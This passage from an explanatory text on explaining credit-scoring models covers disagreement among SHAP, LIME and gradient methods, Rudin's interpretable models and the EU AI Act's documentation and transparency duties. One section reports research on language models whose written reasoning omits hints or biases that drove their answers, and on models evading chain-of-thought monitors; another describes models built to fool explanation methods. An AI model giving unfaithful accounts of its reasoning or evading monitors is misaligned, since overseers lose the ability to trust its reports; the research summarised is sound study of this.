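LIME, a popular alternative to Shapley values, measures influence by generating many slightly altered applications and fitting a simple weighted sum to the model's scores for them. The weights serve as the explanation. Gradient methods instead calculate how fast the score would change if each entry changed slightly.

Data scientists who use explanation methods often find that the methods conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy counting against the applicant and another showed it counting in her favour.

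The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. Disagreement was generally worse for the German borrowers, with 20 facts each, than for US criminal defendants, with seven. It was severe for news articles, where two methods that each ranked the 11 most important words in a text usually gave fewer than a tenth of them the same rank. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a picture mattered, with a correlation of about 0.9, but two gradient methods that rated individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

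Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would trust. In 86 per cent of responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanation methods can disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement does not prove that any of them is faulty. With the toy model's first formula, a gradient method gives the missed payment 0.50 and the move 0.40, while Shapley values gave 0.35 and 0.25. But an applicant who receives one list of reasons cannot tell what it measures, or that another method would have produced a different list. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would save practitioners some confusion, but methods that agree can still mislead.

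Some of the instability comes from the data. Income and savings tend to rise together, so one trained model may rely mainly on income and an equally accurate one mainly on savings. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then differ between them, so it cannot be stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly related. A lender could avoid the conflict by giving up completeness and reporting income and savings as tied.

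### What a share allows anyone to conclude

It is unsafe to conclude from a large share that changing the fact would change the score, or from a share of zero that the fact made no difference, though people naturally do both. Suppose a model uses only income. The shares must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference average, so income's share is the whole gap. If her score equals the average, income's share is zero, even though income completely determines her score and a small rise might cut her risk sharply.

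Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem is general. For any share assigned to a fact, and any pattern in which the score responds to small changes in that fact, some model combines the two, so the share alone cannot reveal the pattern. The theorem applies to SHAP and similar methods when the model is flexible, as neural networks are, and the facts can take a range of values. It does not cover the toy model, where every fact is 0 or 1.

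A theorem about all possible models might matter little for the ones that companies train, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approvals. They then checked whether an explanation could show if the output was sensitive to a fact at all, and which way to change the fact to raise the output. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that examine only small changes sometimes did much better on data in tables, but nobody could predict when they would.

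Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. In their example, about 20,000 runs, a small amount of computation for a loan-scoring model, could detect over 90 per cent of cases in which the output was sensitive to any of ten inputs, with no false alarms, provided that the output could not change too abruptly.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to more methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They count an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the decision itself reveals. For decision trees, which reach a score through a series of yes-or-no questions, SHAP is informative if the series has a known maximum length, but not otherwise. Similarly, a counterfactual is informative if the method guarantees that it is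 the nearest one, because the applicant then learns that the model would refuse every application closer to hers than the counterfactual is. Practical software rarely offers that guarantee.

These results apply when the reader has little other information about the model. A lender can learn something from SHAP if it knows that each decision tree in its software applies at most six tests. An explanation is therefore more useful when the reader also has reliable facts about the model's complexity, which a provider could include in its documentation.

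### When the explainer has something to lose

Engineers debugging their own model want an explanation that exposes its faults. A lender explaining a refusal may prefer one that the applicant cannot contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can be useful for debugging but are unsuitable in cases like the lender's, because whoever produces them has many defensible options. The lender can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and even the model.

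In experiments on diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction about the same patient differently depending on the model. On breast cancer data, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of a model trained on random labels, which had learned nothing useful about cancer.

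A dishonest company could design a model to mislead explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used data on criminal defendants, local crime and German borrowers to build models that decided purely by race or gender. LIME and SHAP mostly attributed the decisions to harmless facts. This was possible because both methods probe a model with artificial cases, which the model can treat differently from real ones.

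A regulator could prescribe a method and a reference group in advance. This would make explanations from different lenders comparable and stop a lender from choosing a convenient reference group after refusing an application. But the prescribed group might still be the wrong one, and the lender would still choose the model.

To check that an explanation matches the model, an inspector must be able to run applications through the model. Bordt and colleagues point out that she can then test the model for discrimination directly and ignore the company's explanations, and this may be the better option.

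### Language models that write out their reasons

A lender that used a language model could read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. That reasoning may not accurately describe how the model reached its decision, just as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong in the earlier example.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested written reasoning on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer after seeing the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should have said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint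 tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found the same gap in recruitment. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), they asked language models to decide which job applicants to interview, and varied the names to suggest a different race or gender. When they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 per cent. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias and contained only ordinary remarks about qualifications. An auditor could have found the bias by swapping the names and comparing the results.

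Later tests gave more encouraging results on difficult tasks. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguished reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that merely accompanies it. When a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write them out, where a reader can find them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in August 2025 after repeating the hint experiment with hints too complicated to use without written working. The models' reasoning almost always revealed these hints.

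This helps little in the loan case. A large language model can probably judge a one-page application without writing out its reasoning, so the text it produces may leave out what determined the answer. Lindsey's remark about newer Claude models suggests that they can do a growing range of tasks this way.

### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks explaining black boxes is the wrong goal for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match its model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the reader does not know which. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation, so it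 needs no separate explanation.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. It can draw on more than 130 facts, and its formula is secret, so a defendant may not discover that a clerical error has raised his score. Rudin's group produced a one-sentence alternative that predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check it against his own record, and anyone who objects to treating young men more harshly can see that it does so.

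Many engineers assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin replies that this is often false when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. A dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple. Several comparisons support her:

- Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), found that COMPAS was right about 65.4 per cent of defendants. A simple formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 66.8 per cent.
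- Caruana and colleagues, who described the asthma case, built a readable model of pneumonia deaths that adds up a separate curve for each fact and a few pairs of facts. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86 per cent of the time. A random forest managed about 85 per cent.

These results do not guarantee that an interpretable model will do as well on every tabular dataset. Reoffending is hard for any method to predict, which leaves a complex model little room to do better. Where an interpretable model is less accurate, the difference may matter. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, half a percentage point means 500 more wrong decisions. Rudin suggests that anyone who wants to use a black box for a serious decision should first have to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. The lender would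 then know how much accuracy it gained by using a score it could not explain.

Interpretable models would also remove much of the freedom that Bordt and colleagues describe, because a lender could not easily misreport a calculation that the applicant can repeat. The lender would still choose which interpretable model to use. Bordt and colleagues expected such models to resist manipulation better, but knew of no research that had tested this when the parties' interests conflict.

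Rudin's case is much weaker for images and language. A single pixel means nothing by itself, unlike a fact on a loan form, so a model has to build its own patterns before it can recognise anything. *This Looks Like That* (2019), a paper from her group by Chaofan Chen and colleagues, describes an image model that identifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in its training pictures, and can display the matches. It lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary networks. But a large neural network still determines what counts as similar, so a person can see that the model matched two wings without being able to follow how. For language, nobody has built a model that is simple enough to follow throughout and can do what large language models do. A lender can therefore reasonably choose an interpretable model to score applicants from a table, but not to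 read their letters.

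## What the technical documentation must contain

The AI Act lets providers use a black box, even for the serious decisions Rudin is concerned about, but they must document how they built and tested the system. Article 11 sets out this duty, and Annex IV lists the minimum that the technical documentation must contain.

Under the current wording of *Article 11*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a provider must finish the documentation before the system goes on the market or into service, and keep it up to date afterwards. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It must also give authorities and notified bodies (independent organisations that assess some systems before sale) enough information to judge whether it does. The documentation is not intended for the refused applicant, and the lender receives a shorter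 document, the instructions for use.

The provider must keep the documentation available for ten years after the system goes on the market, regardless of when a disputed decision was made, according to a guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI. If the software company starts selling its scoring system in January 2028 and a lender uses it to refuse a loan in mid-2037, an authority has about six months left to request the documentation.

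### The nine points applied to loan scoring

The table sorts the nine points of the European Commission's *Annex IV* into seven groups and gives entries that the hypothetical software company might write. The last column refers to Burrell's causes of opacity: secrecy, lack of skill and mismatch.

| Part of the documentation | Sample entry | What a reader learns | Opacity it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
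| Purpose and versions (point 1) | "Estimates the risk of default on consumer loans up to €30,000. Not for mortgages. Version 2.3 replaces 2.2." | Whether the lender uses the system as intended, and which version | Secrecy; some lack of skill |
| Design (point 2a–c, h) | "A neural network turns 30 facts from the application into a risk score. Training minimised squared error." | What kind of model it is and what its developers aimed for | Secrecy |
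| Data (point 2d) | "80,000 loans granted by three banks, 2019–2024. Self-employed borrowers: 4 per cent." | Whose past the model learned from | Secrecy |
| Tests (points 2g, 4) | "10,000 further loans. Accuracy 92 per cent: employees 94, self-employed 74." | How often the model errs, and about whom | Secrecy about errors |
| Limits and human oversight (points 2e, 3) | "Unreliable for self-employed applicants. A loan officer reviews each of their refusals." | When to distrust the score | Lack of skill |
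| Risk management (point 5) | "Risk: wrongful refusals. Measure: manual review. Remaining risk: reviewers defer to the score." | Which dangers the company knew about | Secrecy |
| Changes, standards and monitoring (points 2f, 6–9) | "Version 2.3 added time in job. The company recalculates error rates every three months." | Whether the description still fits the system | Secrecy |

None of these entries removes the mismatch, although the test results let a reader judge the model in spite of it.

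### "General logic" and the relevance of parameters

The provider must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", a phrase that Annex IV does not define. The software company could write that a neural network estimates the risk of default from the facts on the application form, which would be equally true of many competitors' products. A fuller description might add that the network has four layers, that it replaces a missing income figure with the average income, and that each lender sets its own limit for refusals. An inspector could then test the system by submitting applications without an income. But she still could not learn from this description how the network turned one woman's application into a risk of 12 per cent.

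The provider must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters". AESIA seems to use "parameters" to mean the system's inputs, not the numbers that training adjusts, which would be pointless to describe one by one. In its example, the developers of an insulin pump choose blood pressure, pulse and blood sugar as the most significant parameters and leave out blood oxygen because it is hard to measure accurately.

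On that interpretation, the software company would state how strongly income, debts and missed payments affect the score. But SHAP, LIME and gradient methods can rank the same inputs differently, so the statement means little unless the reader knows which method produced it. Annex IV does not require the company to name the method.

Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a list that must suit loan software, medical devices and lifts. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think tank's study of the Act's rules on transparency and accuracy, points out that the technologies and their uses vary so much that useful general criteria are hard to write.

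Other design entries are more concrete. The provider must give reasons for its key choices and disclose trade-offs between the Act's requirements. AESIA illustrates this with software that decides which families receive public aid. Its developers considered it worse to deny aid to an eligible family than to grant it to an ineligible one, so they accepted slightly more grants to ineligible families and documented the decision. An inspector who disagrees with such a choice can challenge it without understanding the model's inner workings.

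### Where the data came from

Transparency proposals often focus on which variables an algorithm uses and how it weights them. Yoo (2024) argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* that readers also need key information about the training data. Annex IV covers this well by requiring the provider to describe where the data came from and how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. For the loan system, the entry on selection would show that the data leave out everyone the banks turned away.

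AESIA also advises providers to explain what the labels in a dataset mean, because a column called AGE might give a patient's current age or their age when they fell ill. It says providers that delete unusual records should give their reasons and include a sample of what they deleted. In the loan data, the deleted records might belong to people with very irregular incomes, who are often self-employed.

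Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) tried out their *TechOps* documentation templates on several systems. One of their examples documents a dataset of skin tones, drawn from photos that customers had sent to an online clothing shop. Readers can quickly see that most of the customers had light skin, so software that relies on the photos may work less well for people with darker skin.

### What an average accuracy hides

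The software company's test used 10,000 past applicants who had received loans. A decision counts as correct if the system would have accepted someone who repaid or refused someone who defaulted.

| Group | Applicants | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 9,000 | 8,460 | 540 | 94% |
| Self-employed | 1,000 | 740 | 260 | 74% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,200 | 800 | 92% |

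The overall figure is an average weighted by the size of each group:

0.9 × 94 + 0.1 × 74 = 92

The self-employed make up only a tenth of the applicants, so readers can conclude very little about them from the overall accuracy. It could still be 92 per cent if the system were right about only 20 per cent of the self-employed, provided that it made no mistakes about employees. The group figures show that the self-employed have an error rate of 26 per cent, more than four times that of employees, and account for almost a third of all errors. Chance cannot explain the gap, since the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points for the self-employed and 0.5 for employees.

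Annex IV requires figures of this kind. Point 3 covers the system's expected overall accuracy and "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the provider intends it to be used. An inspector who compares this entry with the data entry will notice that only 4 per cent of the training loans went to self-employed people. That is a likely but unproven cause of the gap, and the company could test it by retraining the model with more such loans. The European Commission's 2020 claim holds up in one sense, because the inspector has traced a pattern of bad decisions to a choice people made.

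However, the provider chooses which groups to compare. Suppose half of the applicants in each row of the table are women and the system is equally accurate for both sexes within each row. If the company compared only men with women, it would report 92 per cent accuracy for both, which would hide the problem. The relevant comparison may also require data the company does not hold, such as ethnic origin. AESIA tells providers to assess which data they need to analyse discrimination and whether they can feasibly collect them.

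Lucaj and colleagues give an example in which the choice of groups mattered. They documented a model that outlines people's bodies in photos so that a shop can recommend clothing sizes. The model performed well regardless of gender and skin tone, but its accuracy differed slightly by body shape. Even for the shapes with the least accurate results, the average error was smaller than that of a trained person with a tape measure. They still advise developers to test the complete sizing system, because small errors can grow as they pass from one component to the next.

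Accuracy can also be the wrong measure. If 800 of the 10,000 borrowers defaulted, software that accepted everyone would be right 92 per cent of the time too. Point 4 therefore requires the provider to explain why its measures suit the system. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, although they harm different people. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 self-employed borrowers repaid, but the system would have refused 220 of those 900. It would then have denied loans to nearly a quarter of the reliable borrowers in the group. AESIA suggests several measures of unequal treatment that would reveal this, including differences between groups in the chance that a deserving applicant is accepted.

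The provider must include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Signing gives those people a reason to check the figures, although it does not guarantee that the figures are correct.

### Limits, risks and later changes

Point 3 also covers foreseeable unintended outcomes and the measures people need to oversee the system. AESIA gives the example of a family that is entitled to aid but does not receive it because its data are incomplete or unlike anything in the training data. The developers do not intend this outcome, but they can foresee it and warn about it. AESIA recommends giving the people who oversee a system examples of cases where it tends to fail, and advice on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily.

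Such warnings help the loan officer even though he cannot tell how the system produced the score. If he knows that the system is unreliable for self-employed applicants, he can ask a self-employed applicant for her accounts and judge for himself.

Under point 5, the provider describes its risk management system, meaning how it identifies dangers and what it does about them. If something later goes wrong, an authority can use this entry to establish whether the company failed to foresee the problem, or foresaw it and judged the remaining risk acceptable.

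The documentation must also be updated when the system changes. AESIA gives the example of software that helps employers choose whom to promote. If the developers make it faster, they have to revise the list of software libraries, the diagram of components, the instructions and the tests. Retraining a credit model would also call for an update, because its accuracy for self-employed applicants could change even if its overall accuracy stayed at 92 per cent.

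Point 7 requires the provider to list the harmonised standards it has followed, which are European technical standards that give a company a legal presumption of compliance. A provider that has not applied any must describe in detail how it met each requirement by other means. No harmonised standards had been published when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. The process of writing them has drawn complaints about secrecy, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho took up the matter with the European Commission in November 2026.

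Point 8 requires a copy of the provider's declaration that its system complies, and point 9 requires a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The Commission intends to offer a voluntary template for this monitoring, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### What providers may leave out

Annex IV does not require the provider to explain how the system reached a particular decision. It could hardly require this, because the provider must finish the documentation before a lender uses the system on its first customer. Later updates to the documentation cover the system, not the people it has scored. A separate duty covers logs, the automatic records of events while a system runs.

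Annex IV comes closest to addressing individual decisions where it requires a description of the technical measures that help deployers interpret the system's outputs. These measures could include a SHAP chart beside each score, or something much simpler, such as the visual or sound warnings that AESIA mentions.

Providers don't have to use an interpretable model either. The software company must give reasons for its key design choices, including its choice of a neural network, but it doesn't have to report how accurate a simple points table would have been, which is the comparison Rudin wants. AESIA goes a little further in its guide and asks providers to explain how they selected the model and which experiments they ran. A comparison with an interpretable model would fit there, but AESIA doesn't specifically ask for one, and the guide is not binding.

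Annex IV requires the listed information only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", and several items carry a further qualifier such as "where relevant". These exceptions are sensible in principle, since a system whose rules people wrote by hand has no training data to describe. But the provider is the first to decide what applies. If the software company had bought a ready-trained model, it might have left the section on training data almost empty because it considered the data irrelevant to its own work. An inspector would then need the missing information to judge whether the omission was justified.

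### Datasheets and model cards

Annex IV calls for data requirements "in terms of datasheets", a format that researchers had proposed a few years before the Act. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset should come with a document like the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The dataset's creators would answer standard questions about why they created it, what it contains, how they collected the data and who will maintain it.

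Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed similar documentation for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, limits and performance, with separate results for different groups of people. The group figures in Annex IV serve the same purpose as these separate results.

Both formats were voluntary, and their inventors intended developers to publish them. Technical documentation is compulsory, much longer and written for officials. Lucaj and colleagues call datasheets a de facto standard, but consider existing formats too narrow for the AI Act because they lack the detail the Act requires on software versions, human oversight and how a system interacts with other systems.

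### How much detail is enough

In its guide, developed with companies in a Spanish pilot scheme, AESIA interprets Annex IV broadly. Where the annex requires the provider's name, AESIA also asks for the roles and qualifications of the people who developed the system. It asks providers to list each software library with its version and the dates when they added and updated it, to include layered diagrams of the components, and to state the percentage of the code that automatic tests cover.

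Lucaj and colleagues, whose team included staff from Volkswagen and the online retailer Zalando, wanted documentation that engineers would keep up to date. They created separate templates for data, models and applications, so that each team describes only what it knows and refers to the others for the rest. They also recommended keeping a frozen copy of the documentation for each version of a system. This could be decisive for the refused applicant, because she may learn little from a description of version 2.4 if a different version scored her.

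Lucaj and colleagues refined the templates with feedback from 15 practitioners. The 13 without a legal background were largely unaware of what the Act requires. Seven feared that templates covering everything would overwhelm people who work on a single task, and several said that developers would mainly record what their tools could log automatically. Two saw no reason to document hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. The researchers replied that a loan model tuned only for overall performance may approve fewer people from groups that resemble previously rejected applicants. An inspector could use the settings to see what the developers had tuned the model for.

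The two approaches conflict over trade secrets. Lucaj and colleagues advised practitioners that they could describe a model's type and architecture without revealing business-critical details such as fine-tuning strategies or optimisation methods. But AESIA expects a detailed account of how the provider trained and refined the model, and Annex IV itself covers the "methods and steps performed for the development". A company that followed the advice too closely might leave out something the law requires.

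A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may still redact their documentation, because they can assert a trade secret with little evidence, while an authority must show that disclosure is strictly necessary. Authorities do have some leverage, because their staff must keep what they learn confidential, which weakens the case for withholding it, and because a company that fails to supply required information risks a penalty. Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection's *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text hosted by the EU, makes both points and also warns companies against burying important facts in a mass of documents.

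The length of the documentation is a poor measure of whether it is adequate. An inspector needs enough detail to repeat the test on self-employed applicants and get roughly the same result, 74 per cent. That requires the model version, the test data, the lender's limit and the definition of an error. A complete list of software libraries might help her rebuild the system or find a security flaw, but it would not make up for a missing definition of an error.

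### A shorter form for smaller companies

Small and medium-sized enterprises, including start-ups, may provide the information required by Annex IV in simplified form. The 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which exceed the official limits for a medium-sized enterprise but are not yet large companies. The European Commission had proposed the extension in 2025 as part of a package to reduce the cost of complying with the Act.

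A company that chooses the simplified route must use an official form, which the Commission "shall establish" and notified bodies must accept. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published this form. It has released a draft of a different template, for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some deployers must carry out (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Until it publishes the form for technical documentation, a small provider would be wise to prepare the full contents.

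The form will matter for lending, because a company with 20 employees can sell software that scores a million applicants. A wrongful refusal harms an applicant just as much when the provider is small. The form could reasonably omit photographs, diagrams and lists of hardware, but without the group figures an inspector would see only the 92 per cent figure.

### Does documentation make explanations harder to manipulate?

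Bordt and colleagues showed how much freedom a company has when it explains its own decisions. Almada (2023), in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that documentation can restrict this freedom. Some scholars want technical methods that explain a model's outputs, and others want companies to disclose how their systems work, but Almada thinks neither approach is enough by itself. Outside science, people with something to gain can manipulate explanations, and publishing source code may add little to anyone's understanding. But companies have far fewer opportunities to manipulate a system's explanations if they also have to disclose how they develop and use it. Almada therefore regards disclosure as a precondition for explanations, not an alternative to them.

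In the toy loan model, the lender could shift the blame between the missed payment and the move by changing the baseline. Suppose the software company had stated in its documentation, before any refusal, that explanations would use Shapley values and compare each applicant with someone who had neither missed a payment nor moved. The lender would then have to divide the blame between the two facts. If it later blamed the missed payment alone, an inspector could see that it had not followed the documented method. Documentation that gave ages in years would similarly help an inspector catch a lender that grouped them into bands to make age look unimportant. Günther and colleagues' results on decision trees also support Almada, since a reader learns more from a SHAP explanation if the documentation states how complex the model is.

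However, the argument depends on entries that Annex IV does not clearly require. The software company could comply by describing a coloured warning on the loan officer's screen, without naming an explanation method or a baseline. The TechOps model template is better on this point because it has a section for methods such as Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals.

Even a precise entry only prevents the company from changing its method after a refusal. Before writing the documentation, the company can try several models, methods and baselines and document the most flattering combination. It can also lie in the documentation, as it might if it had built a model to fool LIME and SHAP like the one Slack and colleagues built.

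*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc et al., 2023), which Almada co-wrote, objects that AI providers determine what outsiders see and that nobody outside checks whether their explanations are accurate. The same objection applies to documentation that nobody checks. An honest mistake can also mislead an inspector, who may accept a false explanation because it matches a description that the company forgot to update after changing the model.

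Documentation therefore needs to be combined with tests of the system itself. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish controls, which include documentation practices, from tests of how a system behaves, and consider the two complementary.

The need for tests also weakens the claim that disclosure is a precondition. An inspector who can run the toy model on its four possible applications can calculate the Shapley values for any baseline without reading the documentation. With a real system, she would still need the documentation to know which version to run and which baseline the lender had promised to use.

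## What the user of a system is told

The lender receives the instructions for use instead of the technical documentation. The instructions cover much of the same information, but the provider has to write them with the deployer's technical knowledge in mind, as aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* points out. *Recital 72* in the Act's preamble, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that the instructions should help deployers choose a suitable system and give examples of the system's limits where appropriate.

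### What the instructions must contain

The European Commission's *Article 13* calls for information that is "concise, complete, correct and clear". A complete account of a credit-scoring system, for example, is hard to keep concise, so the company that makes the software has to decide which details a loan officer doesn't need. Some items are required for every high-risk system, and others only under certain conditions.

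| Required content | Condition | Sample entry for the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name and contact details | None | "Report unexpected scores to the support desk." |
| Intended purpose | None | "Consumer loans up to €30,000. Not for mortgages." |
| Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that affect them | None | "Accuracy 92 per cent. It falls for applicants with short credit histories." |
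| Circumstances that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk | None | "Do not use the score to screen tenants or job applicants." |
| Features that help explain an output | "Where applicable" | "A chart shows the five facts with the largest Shapley values." |
| Performance for specific people or groups | "When appropriate" | "Employees 94 per cent, self-employed 74." |
| Input data, and relevant facts about the training and test data | "When appropriate" | "Enter income after tax." |
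| Help with interpreting the output | "Where applicable" | "The score is the chance of default within two years." |
| Changes planned before the system went on sale | "If any" | "The company retrains the model every January." |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | None | "A loan officer reviews each refusal of a self-employed applicant." |
| Hardware, expected lifetime and maintenance | None | "Install updates within 30 days." |
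| How to collect, store and interpret logs | "Where relevant" | "Export the log every month." |

For the loan system, the "when appropriate" condition matters most for group results. Annex IV requires these results in the technical documentation without that condition, so an inspector might see the 74 per cent accuracy for self-employed applicants while the loan officer sees only the overall 92 per cent. The software company would struggle to justify withholding the lower figure from the loan officer, because it must always disclose known circumstances that affect accuracy, and self-employment appears to be one.

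The item on explanations requires the company only to describe any features that help explain a score, not to build them. In a separate guide to Article 13, AESIA interprets the item more broadly and expects details that let deployers evaluate the model's internal logic. Nobody could provide those details for a large neural network.

### What it means to interpret a score

Article 13 also covers the design of the system, which must be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A loan officer might need to know whether the applicant's score of 12 per cent is the chance of one missed payment or of a complete default, and whether it covers a year or the life of the loan. The company can explain this for any model, however opaque. The officer might also want to know why the applicant scored 12 per cent and not 6, which is much harder to explain.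 The Act requires only an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency. Since it allows black boxes, an explanation of what the score means must sometimes be enough.

AESIA wants deployers to have both. In its example of software that grants aid to families, officials can see the general criteria, compare decisions about similar families, and find out what would have changed a particular family's decision. To make this easier, AESIA advises providers to use the simplest model that performs well enough. For the aid system, it chooses decision trees and linear regression over neural networks, whose extra accuracy might not matter there.

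The guide also suggests that deployers document simpler alternatives and the accuracy they would lose by using them, which is close to the comparison Rudin wants. A lender would find this hard without the training data, but the software company could do it easily.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Information about limits is useful only if someone can act on it. The European Commission's *Article 14* therefore requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

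- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Users who know what is normal can notice an anomaly without any insight into the model. In one of AESIA's examples, officials see that the software has proposed an unusual amount of aid for a family, compared with what similar families received in the past, and report it to the provider.

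The duty concerning automation bias is weaker, because it only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may treat this as a duty to print a notice. They add that the duty falls on the provider, although many causes of the bias, such as heavy workloads, poor training and a lack of accountability for the result, are under the deployer's control. Article 26 requires the lender to assign competent people to oversight, but a warning from the software company will do little good if the lender gives each officer 80 applications a day. Enforcement would also be difficult, because an authority often cannot establish what the unbiased decision would have been.

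### Acting on a warning about short credit histories

Suppose the refused applicant has had credit for only a year, and the instructions warn that accuracy falls for people like her. This doesn't mean that her true risk is below 12 per cent. It means that her score is weaker evidence than usual, and the officer should give more weight to everything else he knows. Statisticians often correct a weak estimate by moving it towards the average for the group:

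adjusted risk = group average + weight × (score − group average)

The weight is 1 for a fully reliable score and 0 for a useless one. If the weight is 0.4 for people with short credit histories, the result depends on how often they default.

| Group's default rate | Calculation | Adjusted risk | Decision at the 10 per cent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 + 0.4 × (12 − 8) | 9.6% | accept |
| 14% | 14 + 0.4 × (12 − 14) | 13.2% | refuse |

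The same warning could therefore help the applicant or count against her. To apply it properly, the officer needs the group's default rate and some idea of the weight, both of which the company would have to estimate from its test loans. A statement that accuracy falls includes neither. The officer can still sensibly ask for evidence that the model never had, such as a record of rent payments. The warning matters most for scores near the limit. An applicant who scored 60 per cent would stay far above it, at about 29 or 32 per cent depending on which group average is used.

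An applicant with a short history who scored 8 per cent deserves the same scrutiny, because her score is no more reliable. She is less likely to get that scrutiny, because applicants rarely contest an approval.

Group figures, like any error rate, cannot reveal every individual mistake. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Predictions* (2025), some participants saw how accurate an AI was on similar cases. The researchers chose cases so that, for half of the AI's mistakes, this figure was below the overall accuracy of 80 per cent and gave a useful warning, while for the other half it was misleading.

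### Seeing the model does not mean catching its mistakes

If the software company switched to a readable model, the loan officer could see the whole calculation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the best-known test of whether readable models help people notice errors, found that people noticed fewer errors with them. It reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total.

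In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with a model's help. Some had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight facts. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its prediction. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in how they used the model came from the way the researchers presented it.

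People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-fact black box did, although everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The last apartment was included to test whether people would catch a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the model's formula corrected the estimate less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

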